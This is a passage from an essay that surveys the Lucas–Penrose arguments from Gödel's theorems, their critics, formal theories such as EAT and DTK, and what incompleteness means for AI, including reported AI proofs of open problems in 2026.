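If I can do ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence D that I can prove to be true if and only if I am not certain of D. The contradiction then follows:

1. Suppose I am certain of D. Because I can prove how D is related to my certainty, I am also certain that I am not certain of D.
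2. By (c), I am also certain that I *am* certain of D.
3. So I am certain of a contradiction.
4. By (d), this never happens, so the supposition is false and I am not certain of D.
5. D is true if I am not certain of it, so I have now established D.
6. By (a), I can therefore establish that I am certain of D, which contradicts step 4.

This is the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem, with certainty in place of provability, and it never assumes that the reasoner is a machine. Chalmers thinks the first three assumptions are harmless and blames the fourth for the contradiction. People may be sound, but they cannot be certain of it. Penrose's argument assumes that people can be certain they are sound. If this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, the contradiction at the end of his argument is no reason to reject "I am F".

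McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, gives an example without formal logic. Probes in a woman's brain detect what she believes. When an experimenter asks her a question, a light marked "yes" or "no" flashes as soon as she believes that answer. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If she believes it will, the "yes" light flashes and she is wrong. If she believes it won't, the "no" light flashes and she is also wrong. She can avoid error only by not making up her mind. But if she were certain that all her beliefs were correct, she could work out that the "no" light will not flash. She would then believe this, and the light would flash. Thinking harder would not help, so the difficulty isn't a lack of intelligence.

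Penrose replies that contradictions of this kind arise only when a reasoner makes claims about every kind of statement. He compares them to the paradoxes that come from talking about the set of all sets. His own argument needs only statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagines a being that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. The being can privately believe that all its assertions are true without contradicting itself, because D is not a statement about a computation and the being never has to assert or deny it. No machine could be this being, because the being would solve the halting problem.

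This reply works for the imaginary being, but not for a machine. If a machine asserts only that certain computations never halt, "everything I assert is true" is also a claim that a computation never halts, because it means that a search through the machine's assertions will never find one about a computation that does halt. By Gödel's second theorem, a sound machine that can do enough arithmetic cannot establish this about itself. So Penrose has found a real difference between machines and his imaginary being, and people would not be machines if they were certain of their own soundness in the way the being is.

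But he has not shown that people are like this being. A mathematician might be extremely confident that her methods are sound without being able to prove it. She would then be extremely confident of G(F′), but F′ is only supposed to prove what she can prove, so there would be no contradiction. McCullough similarly says that Penrose's premise is about psychology rather than mathematics. Someone who cannot doubt his own soundness can never be convinced that he is a machine, but he could still be one. Penrose wanted a professional logician's opinion of his restricted argument, and logicians have since built formal theories to test it.

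### Mistakes and unassailable truths

McDermott also doubts that mathematicians have the error-free beliefs Penrose attributes to them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and nobody published its flaw until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose separates such mistakes from "unassailable" conclusions, which he marks with a star (the "[STAR]" in McDermott's title). McDermott asks how anyone can tell which conclusions deserve the star. Appearing in a good journal isn't enough, and neither is surviving for a hundred years without a correction. Proof in a formal system can't be the test either, because if people can always use Gödel's theorem to go beyond a system, no system can prove every unassailable truth. McDermott therefore suspects that people judge a conclusion unassailable by a feeling, which can't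 guarantee that the conclusion is true.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that Kempe's ideas became an important part of the correct proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found in 1976. The theorem was true, but the proof that mathematicians had accepted depended on the false claim that two recolourings of a map would never interfere with each other. The example therefore still counts against the idea that mathematicians can reliably tell when they have a proof.

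Penrose is concerned with the ideal by which mathematicians recognise errors, and he asks how they could strive for an ideal beyond computation if they were only computers. The machine described earlier, which asserts that each system is consistent until it finds a contradiction in it, shows how a machine can move towards an ideal that no machine can fully reach. Mathematicians may be doing the same when they gradually correct their mistakes.

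In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also tries to remove the errors by computation. He imagines running many copies of a robot mathematician with different random influences, so that the majority can outvote mistakes caused by chance. McDermott calls part of this argument "quite ingenious" and restates it with human mathematicians instead of robots. In his version, mathematicians get 500 years to decide whether a certain short computation halts and another 500 years to look for errors in their answer. If no wrong answer ever survives, the process is a sound procedure, and there is some true answer it cannot reach.

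To establish that answer, people would have to know exactly what the procedure was and that it never let a mistake through, whatever the random influences. McDermott suspects that nobody could rule out a mistake. Even with the errors removed, Penrose therefore faces the same problem as in his first argument, that a procedure may be sound without anyone being able to tell.

### Feferman's doubts

The logician Solomon Feferman is a more sympathetic critic, since he too is convinced that computational models of the mind are extremely implausible, but he doesn't think Gödel's theorem adds anything to the case against them. He lists several technical errors in the book, including Penrose's claim that a consistent system always remains consistent when its Gödel sentence is added.

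Feferman's counterexample is a theory, F, formed by adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA). F is consistent if PA is. F's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. If F is consistent, so is PA, because F contains all of PA. This contradicts the added axiom, so adding the Gödel sentence to F makes it inconsistent.

Penrose accepted Feferman's technical corrections, and both agree that the corrections do not affect Penrose's main conclusions. Still, one of the errors illustrates McDermott's point, which is awkward for Penrose. He confused the statement that a system is ω-consistent with a statement that some computation never halts, and he believed this firmly enough to publish it in a book about Gödel's theorem.

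Feferman's main concern is the picture of mathematics behind the argument. He thinks it would be ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians search through every possible proof, as a machine that lists theorems does. They find proofs through insight, inspiration and rough guesses based on experience, and only then can the proofs be checked mechanically. He agrees with Penrose that this takes understanding, which he does not think machines can share.

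However, the equivalence between machines and formal systems covers only which theorems they produce, not how the theorems are found. Penrose's argument is also about output, so it cannot show that people have insight and machines lack it. A program can also follow promising guesses, as people do, instead of searching through every possible proof, and the first argument applies to such a program in the same way.

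Feferman also questions how mathematicians know that a formal system is sound. Penrose thinks they understand what the system is about and see that its axioms are true. That is plausible for whole numbers but more controversial for the infinite sets of set theory. Feferman points out that logicians can sometimes justify a powerful system instead by proving that it is consistent if some more trustworthy system is. He thinks all the mathematics that science needs can be justified on the basis of PA. Penrose answers that his argument needs only truths about whether computations halt, which hardly anyone regards as a matter of opinion. This is a reasonable answer about the truths themselves, but it doesn't explain how people could be certain that all their methods lead to truths.

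### From logic to quantum physics

Penrose concludes that the brain does something no computer could even simulate. Since he does not think the mind is beyond science, he infers that physics must contain a process that is not computable. He looks for it in a gap in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a combination of states, called a superposition, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. Standard quantum theory has one rule for how superpositions change over time and another for measurement, and Penrose thinks the two rules are not really consistent.

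Penrose proposes that each state in a superposition bends space and time slightly differently, which makes the superposition unstable, and it soon collapses into one of those states. He suggests that no computer could calculate which one. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Each collapse could change the strength of many connections between nerve cells at once.

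Penrose admitted in 1996 that nobody had yet found the physical theory he was looking for. He also acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for the information processing that Hameroff and his colleagues attributed to microtubules, and that it would be hard to test whether superpositions last long enough there. Critics pointed out that colchicine, a gout drug that breaks down microtubules, does not make patients unconscious. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules in nerve cells are stable enough to resist it.

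Several critics think this proposal depends on the argument from logic. McDermott writes that even a slight flaw in that argument would "knock most of the stuffing out of" the physics. Chalmers agrees that readers who reject the argument have little reason to think physics is non-computable or that thinking needs quantum processes. He adds that quantum events in microtubules seem no better than computation at explaining why anyone has conscious experiences.

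Penrose objects that he has separate reasons to change quantum theory, since physicists need to explain measurement whether or not minds are machines. That is true, but those reasons do not suggest that the new theory must be non-computable. He describes a similar proposal by the physicist Lajos Diósi, as modified by Giancarlo Ghirardi and colleagues, in which chance alone determines the resulting state. It addresses the same problem, and a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate everything in it. Penrose offers some reasons from physics for expecting more than random selection, but calls them "admittedly far from conclusive". The critics are therefore right that his case for non-computable physics rests mainly on the argument from logic.

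That argument may also rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including the one Penrose hopes physicists will find. McCullough points out that if scientists had a complete mathematical theory of the brain, they could use it to define which statements an idealised person would find unassailable. They could then construct a Gödel sentence for people, even if the theory was not computable. If people were certain of their own soundness, this would lead to the same contradiction as before.

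Penrose accepts part of this. He says the missing theory must go beyond a Turing machine that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. It must also go beyond machines with more powerful oracles, each of which solves the halting problem for the machines below it, in an infinite series. He concludes that understanding is "something very mysterious". That is a lot to accept in order to avoid the more ordinary possibility that people are very confident, but not certain, that their methods are sound.

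In a 2024 conversation with Zina Jarrahi Cinker, which the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, Penrose explained why he still believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. The most direct claim about AI in his 1996 reply is easier to test. He predicted that, in most cases at least, sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that had no genuine understanding. As evidence, he cited a set of chess problems that had separated people from computers almost perfectly. Some were designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. A test like this can show what existing programs lack, but it can't show that every future program must lack it too.

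## Gödel's disjunction and what can be proved about minds

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas or Penrose did. In his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both. Philosophers now call this Gödel's disjunction. The lecture was not published until 1995, after his death.

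### Deriving the disjunction

Koellner reconstructs the argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, using three sets of statements:

- F contains the statements that a particular machine, or the equivalent formal system, proves.
- K contains the statements that the idealised mind could prove.
- T contains the true statements.

He assumes that everything in K is true. The argument then runs as follows:

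1. Suppose that some machine matches the mind, so that K = F.
2. Everything in K is true, so everything in F is true, and F is consistent.
3. The statement that F is consistent, Con(F), is therefore true, but by Gödel's second theorem F cannot prove it.
4. K is the same set as F, so the idealised mind cannot prove Con(F) either.
5. The mind cannot refute Con(F), because it proves only truths.

So if a machine matches the mind, Con(F) is absolutely undecidable, which means the idealised mind could neither prove nor refute it. Con(F) is equivalent to the claim that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. That equation would therefore have no such solution, and nobody could ever prove this.

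The argument needs only the assumption that the mind is consistent, which is less than Koellner assumes. A consistent mind can neither prove nor refute Rosser's sentence for F. Without consistency the argument fails, because, as Feferman points out in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, a machine that proves every statement would match an inconsistent mind, and then nothing would be undecidable.

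### What Gödel believed

Gödel thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. He argued that if no machine can match the mind, the mind must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of nerve cells. He also argued that if some mathematical truths are beyond human proof, people cannot have invented mathematics, because a creator knows everything about what he creates.

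Neither inference is secure. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, objects that the first assumes a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain can. Penrose rejects that assumption. Chess is a counterexample to Gödel's claim about creators, since people invented its rules but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Gödel was convinced that no machine matches the mind and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either belief. In the lecture's footnotes he conceded that brain science might one day establish that the brain is a Turing machine, and even describe the part that does mathematics. The logician Georg Kreisel argued similarly in 1972 that Gödel's theorems prevent people from proving mathematically that a particular formal system captures all their correct reasoning, but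 that people could still find other evidence that it does. Feferman calls this the mechanist's "empirical defense", and thinks that no argument from Gödel's theorems can overcome it.

Gödel expected a proof eventually. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that if someone could clear up the "intensional paradoxes", the result would be "a clear proof that mind is not machine". These paradoxes arise when a concept such as truth, proof or belief is applied to itself. Examples are the liar paradox, which concerns truth, and McCullough's story of the woman with probes in her brain. A mind that reasons about all its own proofs, including its proofs about what it can prove, risks similar contradictions. Gödel needed a theory of truth and proof that allowed such reasoning without contradiction, and he thought nobody had found one.

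### A theory of what the mind can prove

Logicians have since written down explicit axioms for the idealised mind, so that they can check what follows from them. Koellner uses a theory called EAT, which grew out of work by John Myhill, William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro. It contains Peano arithmetic and standard rules for truth, such as the rule that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true. It also has four axioms about the idealised mind:

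1. It can prove every law of logic.
2. If it can prove A and "if A, then B", it can prove B.
3. Whatever it can prove is true.
4. If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

The mind can also prove these axioms, so it knows that everything it proves is true. Chalmers derived a contradiction from similar assumptions, but he needed a sentence D that was equivalent to "I am not certain of D". The language of EAT has no such sentence, because it treats "the mind can prove that" as an expression placed in front of a statement, like "not", rather than as a property of the statement's code number. EAT also restricts the word "true" to statements that do not contain it.

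The axioms describe a mind that can prove every law of logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner chose such strong assumptions on purpose, because if they are not enough to show that the mind differs from every machine, weaker ones won't be either.

Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this theory, and Koellner thinks the proof vindicates, at least in some sense, Gödel's description of the disjunction as a "mathematically established fact". The next table lists three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine and the status of each in this theory.

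| Claim | Consistent with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | Yes | Reinhardt (1985) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it | Yes | Timothy Carlson (2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove matches it | No | Reinhardt (1985) |

The last claim fails for the same reason as the mechanist's claim that Raatikainen describes. The mind could prove that the machine was consistent, which the machine itself could not do.

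If "the mind can prove A" is read as "EAT proves A", all four axioms are true. A machine can list everything that EAT proves, so under this reading a machine matches the mind. EAT therefore cannot prove that no machine does. Benacerraf had suggested informally that people might be machines without knowing which machines they are, and Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with the axioms.

Carlson's result, which took a much more sophisticated construction, shows that the mind could even know that it was a machine, as long as it did not know which one. Similarly, a person can know that a safe has a combination without knowing the combination. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose may have overlooked this distinction. It is easy to mistake a proof that the mind cannot know it is any particular machine for a proof that it is not a machine.

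These results show that Lucas's conclusion does not follow from EAT's axioms, so proving it requires further assumptions. They do not show that the mind is a machine. Koellner says only that EAT "would seem to" cover the assumptions behind Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument, because neither Lucas nor Penrose states all of them.

### Penrose's new argument and the liar

EAT cannot express Penrose's second argument. The speaker supposes "I am F", adds this to F as an axiom, and reasons about the truth of everything the enlarged system proves. Some of those theorems are about what the speaker can prove, and the speaker's proofs may themselves be about truth. "True" and "provable" therefore have to apply to statements that contain those same words, which leads to the paradoxes.

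In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* (2003), Shapiro concluded that if these words apply without restriction, Penrose's premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make his reasoning invalid or require further assumptions. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, works out in detail which principles the argument needs. Three of them concern truth alone:

- (a) If A, then "A" is true.
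- (b) If "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, then "B" is true.
- (c) A statement of arithmetic is true exactly when it holds, so "0 = 1" is not true.

Let L be the statement "L is not true". The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that L is not true. That is what L states, so L holds, and by (a) it is true. This is a contradiction, so L must be true.
2. If L is true, what L states is wrong, so "not L" holds. By (a), "not L" is true as well.
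3. By the laws of logic, L and "not L" together imply 0 = 1. By (a) and (b), "0 = 1" is therefore true.
4. This contradicts (c).

None of these steps refers to minds or machines, so, as with Chalmers's objection, the contradiction at the end of Penrose's argument is no reason to reject "I am F". Stern also tried applying the principles only to statements that do not contain the word "true", but they were still inconsistent, this time because of a sentence about what the mind can prove. He thinks the argument cannot be repaired.

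Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests the argument in DTK, a theory that avoids these paradoxes and extends an account of truth that Feferman published in 2008. Some statements in DTK, such as the liar, are not "determinate", meaning they are neither true nor false. The mind can know only determinate statements, so it cannot always move from deriving a statement to knowing it.

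Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Gödel's disjunction is provable there, but neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted. This still holds under stronger principles about what the mind can prove, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that other plausible theories of truth would not help Penrose either.

The result for machines depends on which statements the comparison covers. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that Koellner's result concerns statements of arithmetic. If the comparison also includes statements about truth and knowledge, DTK proves that no machine matches the mind. But this conclusion is not determinate, so nobody can infer that it is true.

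Corradini and Galvan then derive a weaker but determinate conclusion that the mind and any given machine must differ in some way. They take this as clear evidence that minds are not machines. However, they acknowledge that the machine may differ by proving arithmetical statements that the mind cannot know, in which case the mind cannot know that the machine is consistent. Their conclusion therefore does not support the idea that people can grasp mathematical truths that no machine can prove.

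Stern found another theory of truth, KFC, in which a short argument does prove that no machine matches the mind. Every formal system with ordinary logic proves "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence. In KFC neither L nor "not L" is true, so "L or not L" isn't true either. The mind proves only truths, so it cannot prove "L or not L", which every machine proves.

In this argument, the mind differs from machines only because it cannot prove a law of logic, which is not the kind of difference Lucas or Penrose had in mind. Stern also rejects the argument, because it depends on a "pathological feature" of KFC. Under KFC, every formal system with ordinary logic counts as proving something untrue, even if its only axioms are those of arithmetic.

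Per Lindström analysed Penrose's new argument in 2001 and again in 2006, and also found it inconclusive. According to Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas or Penrose, but they disagree about what is wrong. Some disagreement is to be expected, at least about the new argument, because its fault depends on which theory of truth is used. Every step is valid under Stern's principles, but those principles are inconsistent. DTK's principles avoid the paradoxes, but they don't make every step valid.

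### Which mind?

All these theories treat K as a definite set of statements. Avron denies that "everything humans can prove" is such a set, so he also denies that Gödel established his disjunction mathematically. He adds that the same derivation works for many other choices of K that have nothing to do with people. The table gives three examples, which are limited to statements of arithmetic and assume that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound.

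| What K contains | Does a machine match K? | Does K leave any truth undecided? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that PA proves | Yes | Yes |
| Everything that follows from PA and all truths of the form "this machine never halts" | No | Yes |
| Everything that at least one sound formal system proves | No | No |

The last set contains every truth, because any truth can be an axiom of some sound system. Gödel's disjunction holds in all three cases, which illustrate the three possibilities he listed. Which alternative is true therefore depends on how K is made precise. Gödel's theorems cannot show which set, if any, corresponds to the human mind.

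Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose. Several contributors to a 2016 collection of essays on the disjunction, which Raatikainen reviewed, raise this problem. Timothy Williamson argues that there is no principled place to stop extending what counts as provable, so every mathematical truth is provable in principle. That would make K like the last set in the table. Shapiro doubts that any notion of what an idealised human could know is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against mechanism. Koellner raises the possibility that, on some interpretations, both of Gödel's alternatives are absolutely undecidable.

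Feferman points out that no individual lives long enough to prove infinitely many theorems, and the human race probably won't last long enough either. K is therefore an idealisation that has to describe what people could do "in principle", including understanding statements of unlimited length.

Real mathematicians do not all accept the same proofs either. Penrose claimed that if a correct argument convinces one mathematician, it will convince any other who fully understands it. Avron replies that most mathematicians now accept proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but for most of history almost all rejected them. He also cites Gödel's disjunction, which Gödel considered established, although Feferman did not accept the proof.

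Koellner is sceptical about the terms of the debate. He compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and then proceeds rationally. He thinks the idealisation is already unjustified in the first axiom, which lets the mind prove every law of logic. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the idealised mind to prove something about people. It does not weaken his case against Lucas and Penrose, because he accepts the idealisation only to show that their conclusion does not follow from it.

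### Feferman's open-ended rules

Feferman also thinks the debate compares the wrong things. Linguists try to explain how speakers form sentences, not just which sentences they could form. Similarly, a mechanist should try to explain how people find proofs, rather than only producing the same theorems. That suggests looking for rules that constrain mathematical thought but leave people free to choose what to do at each step.

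Ordinary formal systems are unlikely to supply these rules, because each has a fixed language. PA's induction axioms, for example, cover only the properties that its language can express. Mathematicians, however, accept induction for any meaningful property, including properties that involve concepts nobody has invented yet. Feferman therefore proposes that a finite number of such open-ended principles constrain all mathematical thought, although mathematicians can always add new concepts.

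This would allow people to go beyond PA without adopting a new rule of induction. Suppose a mathematician who accepts induction in this open-ended way acquires the concept of a true statement of arithmetic and the basic principles that govern it. Tarski proved that PA cannot define this concept. She can now apply induction to the property "every statement that PA proves in at most n steps is true". This shows that all of PA's theorems are true, so PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

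Feferman has several reasons for thinking the language of mathematics is open-ended. Mathematicians have been adding concepts since ancient Greece, and even set theory does not directly capture all the current ones. For example, it can treat "small" categories (collections of mathematical objects and the relations between them), but not the general notion of a category. The concept of truth can also be added repeatedly, since each enlarged language has a notion of truth that it cannot define.

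However, open-ended rules are only as reliable as the concepts people use with them. Feferman's example is the concept of a number that a computer could feasibly reach. The number 1 is feasible, and if a number is feasible, the next one seems to be feasible too. Induction then implies that every number is feasible, including numbers far too large for any computer to reach.

Feferman believes something like his proposal is true, but he calls it "admittedly rather speculative" and does not think the mind as a whole is mechanical. His proposal also leaves open where new concepts come from. If a computer program could supply them all, a machine could list everything provable with their help, and Gödel's theorems would apply to that list. If no program could, people could follow a fixed set of open-ended rules and still prove things that no single machine could list.

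## What incompleteness means for the machines people build

Gödel's theorems limit any machine whose outputs are the theorems of a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. A language model is not such a machine. Each step of its program is a calculation that even Robinson arithmetic could prove correct, but the calculation only gives a probability for each possible next token, and the sentences made from these tokens need not follow from any axioms. As McDermott told Penrose, a computer can follow its program perfectly and still print contradictions.

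A model that picks tokens at random, and gives every token a nonzero probability, could print any sentence that fits within its length limit, including a given system's Gödel sentence and its negation. Incompleteness therefore doesn't prevent the model from printing any particular short statement. It implies only that no machine can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. A machine could fall far short of listing every truth and still outdo people on every question they have ever settled.

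### Machines that may be wrong

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. The theorems of logic limit machines that must never be wrong, but not how much intelligence a machine can show if it is allowed to make mistakes.

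A program could judge whether Turing machines halt on a blank tape by running each one for 47,176,870 steps and answering "never halts" if it is still going. That number is BB(5), the most steps any two-symbol, five-state machine takes before halting, so the program is right about every two-symbol machine with up to five states. It always gives an answer, but it is wrong about some six-state machines, which halt much later. A program that answered only when it found a proof in a sound system would never be wrong, but by Turing's theorem it would sometimes search forever.

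A machine can make mistakes without being intelligent, as the step-counting rule does. But Turing thought mistakes and originality go together. In a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he attacked the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and suggested that mathematicians risk mistakes because they sometimes hit on entirely new methods.

### Adopting new axioms

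Mathematicians can look for new axioms when their existing ones do not settle a question. They can't prove that the new axioms are true, but Gödel argued in 1947 that an axiom might have so many independently checkable consequences that people would have to accept it, much as physicists accept a successful theory.

A machine can use the same kind of evidence. Suppose it works in Peano arithmetic and considers adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It searches through a trillion proofs without finding a contradiction, and the axiom follows from stronger theories that have served mathematicians well, so the machine adopts it. Its reasons are fallible, as a mathematician's are, but it can now prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.

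Such evidence can mislead both people and machines. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a certain running total connected with prime numbers always stays within a certain limit. The conjecture holds for every number anyone has checked, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails for some number. A machine that had added the conjecture to standard set theory as an axiom because of these checks would have been using an inconsistent system without detecting the problem.

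Even a machine that chose its axioms well would leave some questions open. If its program determines every axiom it will ever adopt, and it never withdraws one, the machine is equivalent to a single formal system, with a Gödel sentence that it will never prove if it is consistent. A machine that withdraws axioms when they fail can do better, like the one described earlier that keeps revising its assumptions about consistency. But no program, however often it revises its answers, eventually settles on the right answer to every question of arithmetic. A machine that also learns from people or experiments might get axioms that its program alone would not have produced, though nobody has shown that people can settle every question either.

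### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems, most of them since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The zeros carry detailed information about how prime numbers are distributed.

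On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the next day.

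Checking Alpöge's proof meant confirming that its theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, rather than an easier statement that resembled it, and that every step was valid. Two comparison tools found that the theorem matched the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several independently written proof checkers accepted the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 of its modules compiled and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

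Nobody can check the proof by reading it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

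A Lean proof is much less informative if nobody compares it with the argument it is supposed to represent. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. According to company figures collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, and a second model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares one step of the written proof with its Lean version and finds that the Lean version proves a weaker statement.

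Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team reported the mismatch in October, still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Other results need less checking. Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old idea about when certain functions can be reversed, and published a formula that contradicts it. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg plays down the result because machines are good at searching through large numbers of formulas. That objection is weaker against a long proof.

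The table gives the latest reported position on these and other results, some of which come from Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

| Problem | Announced in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | July | Explicit counterexample published |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force on the fluid | 8 September | Lean proof published, but it does not match the paper |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's | 6 October | Follows from the verified proof of the full hypothesis |
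| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October | AI's output published for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on the speed of algorithms | 26 October | AI's disproof published for experts to study |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another million-dollar problem | 26 October | OpenAI is withholding its 1,147-page proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Several proof checkers accept it |
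| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | 20 November | Claimed by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster |

People contributed very different amounts to these results. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in his repeated attempts with Claude, while almost all of the 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a simple prompt. The magazine also says that the search for elliptic curves of high rank (equations with an unusually rich supply of solutions in fractions) shows AI's current limits.

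### What the proofs test

The results of 2026 are strong evidence against practical forecasts that machines would lack the understanding needed for serious mathematics. Even experts who expected rapid progress underestimated it. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050 and thought it would need a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. Alpöge released his proof the following month.

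Whether the machines understand what they prove depends on what understanding is. If understanding is the ability to connect distant fields, abandon a bad approach and find a good one, the machines clearly have a lot of it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combines things that people "had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used completely different methods.

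Tao complained afterwards, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." This is a serious complaint about how little people benefited, but it does not show that the machine lacked understanding. A mathematician who solved a problem and refused to explain how would leave everyone else in the same position. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a more relevant doubt, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

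None of this bears on Gödel's disjunction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's standard axioms, so the hypothesis is a theorem of one fixed formal system. A program that listed that system's theorems would eventually reach the hypothesis, though not within the lifetime of the universe. Claude found the proof far faster but did not go beyond what a formal system can prove.

A machine can print any finite list of theorems, so however many theorems mathematicians prove, their results cannot show that the human mind surpasses every machine. Nor could any number of AI proofs show that some machine can prove everything an idealised mind could.

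### Aaronson's verdict on Penrose

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, published a week before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) rejects Penrose's argument against AI. He takes Penrose to have claimed that AI could never work because Gödel's theorem and self-reference involve something that brains can capture and programs can't. He believes most experts also think this claim was wrong. He argues that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks with clear enough standards of success, and that nobody had to build self-reference into it.

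Models can discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, better than most people can. According to Aaronson, they acquired this ability in the same training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares this with electronic computers, which can run programs on their own code although nobody designed them specially for it. He observes that the great uses of self-reference in logic were to prove that certain things are impossible.

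The point that nobody needs to build self-reference into a machine is a better objection to Douglas Hofstadter than to Penrose. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers to expect that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. Penrose used self-reference to argue that machines have a limit, so he could accept the point about design, and the evidence against him is instead what the machines can do.

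A defender of Penrose could reply that his arguments concern certainty and conscious understanding, so no list of solved problems can refute them. Aaronson regards consciousness as extremely mysterious and allows that, for all anyone knows, Penrose could be right that it involves exotic physics. According to *Un article de Google DeepMind* (2026), Penrose has said in an interview that Gödel's theorem shows AI will never be conscious.

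A defender who replies this way keeps the claim about consciousness but gives up much of what made Penrose's position interesting. Penrose also held that the brain does something no computer could simulate, and that questioning would usually expose a machine without understanding. If a machine can produce the same mathematics without consciousness, mathematical ability is no longer evidence that consciousness is beyond computation. The defender could still insist that some future question will reveal a difference, but would need a reason to expect one.

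### A theorem about accuracy and trust

A rigorous recent attempt to derive limits on AI from Gödel's ideas avoids these claims about the mind. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that take an instance of a task and either answer it or abstain, for example by printing "don't know". They define three properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer. If it chooses answers partly at random, every answer that has any chance of appearing must be correct.
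- **Trust:** a group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning:** the system has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that if a system is accurate and people trust it, those people can solve some instance that it cannot.

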